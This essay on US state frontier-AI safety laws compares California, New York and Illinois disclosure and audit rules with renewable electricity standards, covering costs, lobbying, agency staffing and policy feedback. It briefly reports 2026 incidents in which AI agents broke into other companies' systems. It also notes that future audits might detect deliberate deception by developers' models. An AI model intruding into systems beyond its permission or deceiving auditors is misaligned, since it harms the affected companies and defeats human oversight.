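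Writers on AI have so far made little use of this record. The closest published comparison, Resources' *Four Lessons from Energy and Climate Policy for Governing Artificial Intelligence*, covers catastrophic risk, local opposition to energy projects, funds that save oil revenue, and job losses, but not renewable standards. Any parallel between those standards and frontier AI laws is therefore an inference from the two histories, and the AI history is little more than a year long.

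### Will compliance get cheaper?

Solar panels became cheaper because factories made much the same product millions of times. Some of the work of complying with a disclosure law is also repetitive. A company that has written one safety framework can revise it each year, and most of the same documents will work in California, New York and Illinois. Supporters of the Illinois act say it formalizes practices that many leading developers already claim to follow, according to *Illinois Passes Landmark AI Safety Bill Requiring Audits of AI Companies*. If so, disclosure cost those companies little from the start.

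Audits may not follow the same path, because the product being audited keeps changing. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a detailed proposal for an auditing industry, warns that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks. It recommends automating procedures where possible and using AI to summarize material that a company considers too sensitive to share. Both would save money, but the paper also recommends that auditors see more confidential information and examine whole companies instead of single models. The complete audit could therefore become more expensive even if each procedure becomes cheaper.

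NetChoice, a trade association for internet companies, warned Illinois legislators about unknown compliance costs. Its written testimony, *Illinois SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (Bos 2026), argued that every dollar spent on compliance is a dollar not spent on improving AI or making it safer, but did not estimate the total. If an audit cost $5 million a year, the smallest company the requirement covers would spend 1 percent of its revenue on it, and a company with $10 billion in revenue would spend 0.05 percent. No actual costs will be on record until developers commission the first compulsory audits in 2028.

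Limits on AI development could become more expensive as AI becomes more valuable, whereas renewable electricity targets became cheaper to meet as the technology improved. A two-week delay to a product that earns $5 billion a year postpones about $190 million of revenue. If the next version earns $20 billion a year, the same delay postpones about $770 million.

### Who would lobby for a stricter law?

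The businesses most like renewable developers are those that would sell audits, and there are few of them so far. Brundage and colleagues report that evaluators usually work under private contracts whose terms vary widely, and that companies sometimes don't disclose who tested their models. Many people with the right skills own shares in frontier AI companies, which creates a conflict of interest, but excluding them all could leave too few auditors.

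An interest group is nevertheless forming. *Frontier AI Auditing* has several coauthors who work for organizations that test models, certify products or insure AI risks, including METR, Apollo Research, UL Solutions and the AI Underwriting Company. The paper recommends that governments require audits before buying AI for fields such as health and defense, which would create customers for some of these organizations. These coauthors contributed as individuals and did not necessarily agree with every recommendation.

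Auditing AI companies would be a small business compared with building renewable power. The law firm Akerman estimates that the Illinois act covers perhaps a dozen companies. If each paid $5 million for a yearly audit, auditors would receive $60 million a year. Barbose reports that in 2025 developers added about 15 gigawatts of renewable capacity that could count towards state electricity standards. At roughly $1 billion per gigawatt, that construction would cost $15 billion, or 250 times as much.

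Auditors might also hesitate to offend their clients. In financial auditing, regulators and professional bodies start to question an auditor's independence when one client provides 10 or 15 percent of its fees. If four firms divided a dozen AI developers equally, each developer would provide a third of its auditor's income from this work. The auditors would want the law to keep requiring audits, but they would have reason to stay silent about a limit on computing power that their clients opposed. Large accounting firms would depend less on any one developer. Daniel Didech, the act's sponsor in the Illinois House, expects some of them to enter the market, and they already know how to lobby.

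Insurers could push for audits if they had to pay for damage caused by AI. Brundage and colleagues say some insurers are trying to exclude AI from their policies, while others have begun to sell special cover for it. An insurer that excludes a risk has little reason to care how well a developer manages it. Corporate customers might demand audits even if no law required them, much as they now buy renewable power. Barbose reports that power sold directly to particular customers, mostly companies, accounted for a third of the renewable capacity added in 2025.

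Developers have given more support than auditors or insurers. OpenAI and Anthropic backed the Illinois act, which passed the House 110 to 0 and the Senate 52 to 5. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* says a key participant in the debate helped the bill by suddenly changing position to support it. Trade groups including NetChoice, TechNet and the Chamber of Progress opposed the bill. The Chamber of Progress lists Google, Apple and Amazon among its partners.

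AI companies that already publish frameworks benefit when the law makes their rivals do the same, but they do not necessarily benefit when the requirements increase again. A wind developer, by contrast, sells more power when a state raises its target from 33 to 50 percent. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, told Wired that the company's policy was to pass a series of similar state laws. Capitol News Illinois' *Bill regulating powerful AI models advances* reported that industry lobbyists had urged legislators to establish a "de facto" national standard. A company that wants uniform rules has a reason to resist the first state that goes further.

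Legal Planet argues that early climate policy should encourage long-term investment, because people who have invested will defend the policy that made their investment valuable. A wind farm lasts for decades and is worth less if the standard disappears. A disclosure law creates hardly any such assets. An audit requirement creates a few, such as training programs and secure testing facilities, but Illinois is the only state that requires audits.

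### Can developers pass on the cost?

Regulators let a utility recover approved costs from households that often have no other supplier. AI developers can set their own prices, but their customers can switch to a competitor. *Four Lessons* points out that most major AI companies are not yet profitable, so their investors would bear any cost that customers refused to pay.

This hardly matters for disclosure and audits, since even an expensive audit would cost a small fraction of a large developer's revenue. It matters much more for limits on computing power. If a law bound every large developer, they could raise their prices together, as electricity suppliers do under a standard, but they would still lose customers to smaller developers and foreign companies that the law didn't cover.

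A cap would also leave a developer owning chips that it could not use as it wanted. The developer would then be more like FirstEnergy, whose power plants lost value, than like a California utility that could charge customers for a wind contract. OpenAI's and Anthropic's support for audits is therefore weak evidence of how they would respond to limits on development.

### Is there a number to raise?

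AI safety has no unit of measurement like the megawatt-hour. *Exploring Known Unknowns in the AI Regulatory Landscape* points out that no standard measure shows whether a law makes models safer or reduces harm, and that most international indexes simply count laws and strategies. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee noted that SB 53 sets no particular standard for what companies disclose. A developer must explain how it manages catastrophic risk, but the law does not define how much risk is too much.

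Frontier AI laws do contain numbers, but these determine which companies must comply, how quickly they must report and what they pay for a violation. The computation threshold can also go out of date. Leicht argues in *A Moving Target* that if SB 1047 had become law in 2024, its thresholds would not have reliably identified the most advanced models a year later. Developers had found other ways to improve a model, such as using more computation when it answers.

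Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance for audits, and a legislature could in principle raise the required level one step at a time. The first level matches the best current practice and relies heavily on what the company tells the auditor. The second gives the auditor more confidential information and covers the company as a whole. The two highest levels, where auditors could increasingly detect deliberate deception, are not yet technically possible. The levels measure how far an audit can be trusted, so even a dangerous model could receive a highly reliable audit.

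California's proposed SB 27 comes closer to an electricity standard because it would set a minimum for spending on safety and security, which legislators could raise every few years. But the minimum would be easier to evade than a renewable electricity target, because companies could relabel ordinary research as safety research, while utilities cannot count coal power as wind power.

### Changing a number and adding a new duty

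Legislators have found it easy to change the numbers in AI laws, whether to tighten or loosen them. New York and Illinois set shorter reporting deadlines than California. But late amendments to California's SB 53 cut its maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to an analysis by the California Legislature, and New York later made the same cut to its penalty for a first violation.

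Another late amendment proved more important than the penalty. Shortly before the final votes, the legislature dropped a broader definition of critical safety incident and limited some categories to incidents that caused harm. As a result, when AI agents broke into other companies' systems in 2026 without injuring anyone, it was unclear whether companies had to report it.

New kinds of duty have been harder to enact. Audit requirements failed with SB 1047 and were dropped from New York's law before one passed in Illinois. No state has enacted a limit on development. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, likewise finds that the strictest state bills on frontier models failed while more moderate ones became law. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the Illinois audit requirement as part of a wider shift from disclosure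 to verification.

Electricity laws rarely needed a change of this kind. California used the same kind of certificate for its 60 percent target as for its 20 percent target, and it made the 100 percent target easier to meet by accepting more sources of power. Moving an AI law from disclosure to audits requires auditors and standards that the disclosure law did not create, and a limit on computing power requires meters, definitions and inspectors that an audit law may not create.

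### Do the states have enough staff?

California's governor proposed two positions and $618,000 a year for the Office of Emergency Services to carry out SB 53, according to the California Senate Budget and Fiscal Review Committee's *Subcommittee No. 5 Agenda* (2026). The same budget proposed three positions and $668,000 to help local governments plan pet rescues during evacuations. If a dozen large developers each send a risk summary every three months, the two employees working on SB 53 will receive 48 a year, plus any incident reports. They could read all of these but could hardly check the technical claims.

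The state's Department of Justice, which enforces the law, would get eight positions and $2.2 million. The Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) can also draw on other staff because it handles the reports through its cybersecurity center, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*.

AB 1 would give the office the power to issue emergency orders to AI developers, but its record with another technical project is discouraging. The office expected to finish a new 911 system by 2022, at an estimated five-year cost of $132 million. The state has since spent $456.6 million, and the office now plans to finish in 2030. Replacing a telephone network and evaluating an AI model both require an agency to judge the work of companies that know more than it does, though the two tasks are otherwise not much alike.

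New York chose a financial regulator and let it charge developers for its costs, so its budget should depend less on the legislature. The regulator's new office will assess large developers and publish a report every year, according to Government Technology. In January 2026 Governor Hochul proposed a broader office in the same department to enforce several of the state's technology laws (Bloomberg Government, *Gov. Hochul Unveils New AI Watchdog Agency as NY Tech Laws Mount*, 2026). Illinois relies on private auditors, so it doesn't need to hire many experts of its own, but it is less able to judge whether an audit is any good.

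All these agencies compete for experts against companies that can pay much more. Of the people who wrote or advised on the Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify*, one has since joined the Office of Emergency Services, another Anthropic, and a third OpenAI.

Agencies can improve with practice, as California's utility regulator did. It issued its first renewable rules many months late, but by 2015 supporters of a higher target were citing its evidence. California's AI recommendations of November 2026 suggest that the state can already bring in outside experts for a short study, but it has not yet shown that it can keep enough of them to supervise companies every day.

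### Would stricter rules bring investment?

Electricity standards promised local construction, whereas Bos predicted that an audit requirement would drive AI developers to other states. This seems unlikely, because moving would not exempt a company from the law. New York's act, for example, covers models that companies develop or deploy in the state, according to Bloomberg Government's *New York’s RAISE Act Is the Blueprint for AI Regulation to Come* (2026). A company would have to stop serving customers in New York to avoid it.

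A state might attract auditors instead. Virginia has told a legislative commission to recommend a system for licensing them, and the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits of frontier AI* suggests that the state could become a good place to start an audit company. The coalition advocates for such laws and advised legislators on audit bills in Illinois and California. Even if it is right, a few offices of specialists would not bring rural legislators' districts the rent for landowners and tax revenue for schools that wind farms brought.

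### Does public concern last between incidents?

Pew Research Center surveys found that 37 percent of Americans were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in 2021, 52 percent in 2023 and 50 percent in 2025. Concern rose and stayed high without a single dominant incident. States also do not seem to need a disaster to act. California and New York passed their laws in 2025, and the Illinois legislature voted for audits before the attack on Hugging Face.

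But most of this concern is about issues that frontier AI laws don't cover. Resources reports that local opposition has stopped or delayed roughly $156 billion of data center investment, and that more than a dozen states have recently considered pausing construction. It also predicts a strong public backlash if AI destroys many jobs. According to CalMatters (2025), critics of SB 53 complained that its definition of catastrophic risk leaves out environmental damage, disinformation and discrimination. Legislators could respond to worried voters by passing laws on any of these subjects without changing frontier safety laws.

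The incidents of 2026 affected what California politicians proposed. Within months, the governor ordered a study of kill switches and resident auditors, and legislators introduced their bills in December. The incidents explain the timing of these proposals better than pressure from an organized industry does. The proposals could lose support if nothing similar happens in 2027, whereas renewable developers wanted new contracts every year, whether or not there had been an energy crisis.

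### Does a weak first law help or hinder a stronger one?

A modest law can end a political argument because companies that have built their procedures around it, legislators who have claimed credit for it, and states that have copied its text all have a reason to defend it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three state laws as a common regulatory model with the same core. New York had to cut back its own law to fit that model.

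*The Case for Mandatory Pre-Deployment Safety Audits* raises a more basic objection to starting with disclosure. It argues that competition pushes developers to release models too soon, and that only a binding outside standard can stop them. On this view, companies can comply with a disclosure law for years without becoming any safer, while politicians believe they have dealt with the problem. The danger would be greater if Congress displaced state laws at the same time. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) warns that the state rules could disappear before anyone has built the tests and trained the assessors that a federal system would need.

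However, a demanding first law may not survive. In 2024, Colorado passed a broad law on discrimination by AI systems. After political pressure and a lawsuit by the AI company xAI, which the federal government joined, the state repealed the law before it took effect and enacted a smaller one. California's governor vetoed SB 1047 but signed the more modest SB 53 a year later. A state with a modest law in force at least has definitions to amend, an agency that receives reports, and companies used to writing them.

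A requirement can also create the industry it needs. Bos objected that Illinois was making companies hire auditors who did not exist, to apply standards nobody had written. Another trade group, the Computer & Communications Industry Association, wanted the state to study the question first, as Virginia and Connecticut had done. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, replies that the audits do not start until 2028 and that the requirement will encourage people to develop the methods. Texas solved a similar problem by ordering power lines before developers had built the wind farms. The paper gives good reason to expect that auditors will appear, but less reason to expect that they will be good by 2028.

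The events of 2025 and 2026 count against the idea that passing a weak law prevents stronger ones. Illinois added audits within ten months of SB 53, and two months later California had passed two laws on auditors. AB 1 followed less than fifteen months after SB 53, whereas California took just over four years to first change its renewable standard. Advocates did not take a year off from big political battles to concentrate on carrying out California's law, though MultiState had said they might.

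It is harder to show that the weak law, SB 53, caused the stronger proposals. Its supporters expected its reports to supply evidence for the next law, but much of what the public learned about the 2026 incidents came from voluntary disclosures. The idea of requiring audits did not come from experience with SB 53 either, since SB 1047 had already included them. SB 53's clearest contributions were a text that other states could copy and a gap that critics could point to.

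The Illinois audits may provide a better test. Auditors will check whether developers follow their own frameworks, and *Show Your Work* notes that several contain promises too vague to check, such as that the company "may also" ask for outside advice. If auditors report this publicly, legislators will have good evidence for requiring specific commitments. But the fine of up to $3 million for breaking their own promises also gives companies a reason to make fewer of them. If frameworks become vaguer before 2028 as a result, the audits will be less useful and a further law will be more necessary.

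### Decades for electricity, months for AI

Electricity laws gave suppliers a long time to adjust, with 30 years to reach 100 percent in Hawaii and 27 in California. The distant deadlines also let legislators leave their successors to answer for most of the cost. AI laws usually take effect within a year or two, so the legislators who pass them have to answer for the cost themselves.

A long delay would make an AI law much less useful. If a developer releases a major model every six months, it will release three between the signing of the Illinois act and the start of the audit requirement. Brundage and colleagues note that official standards usually take years to revise, while AI capabilities can change completely within months. *Four Lessons* points out that the worst effects of climate change lie decades away, while some experts expect catastrophic risks from AI within several years.

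Legislatures could keep up better by deciding in advance what should trigger a stricter rule. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) recommends borrowing a method from the US Food and Drug Administration. The maker of a medical device that uses AI can get approval for a defined range of future changes, and any change outside that range needs a new review. An AI law could likewise name the capabilities and test results that would bring in outside experts. Developers have written such thresholds into their own safety policies, but they decide for themselves whether a model has crossed one.

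Policy feedback also takes time. California passed its first renewable law in 2002, and it took until 2011 for more than forty organizations to back an increase. Auditors and insurers have had only a year to organize around SB 53, so their weakness in 2026 does not show that they will stay weak. But if they also need nine years, developers will have released many generations of models before a strong lobby exists. For the next few years, stricter AI laws will probably depend more on elections, incidents and the attitudes of a few large developers than on any industry that the first laws created.
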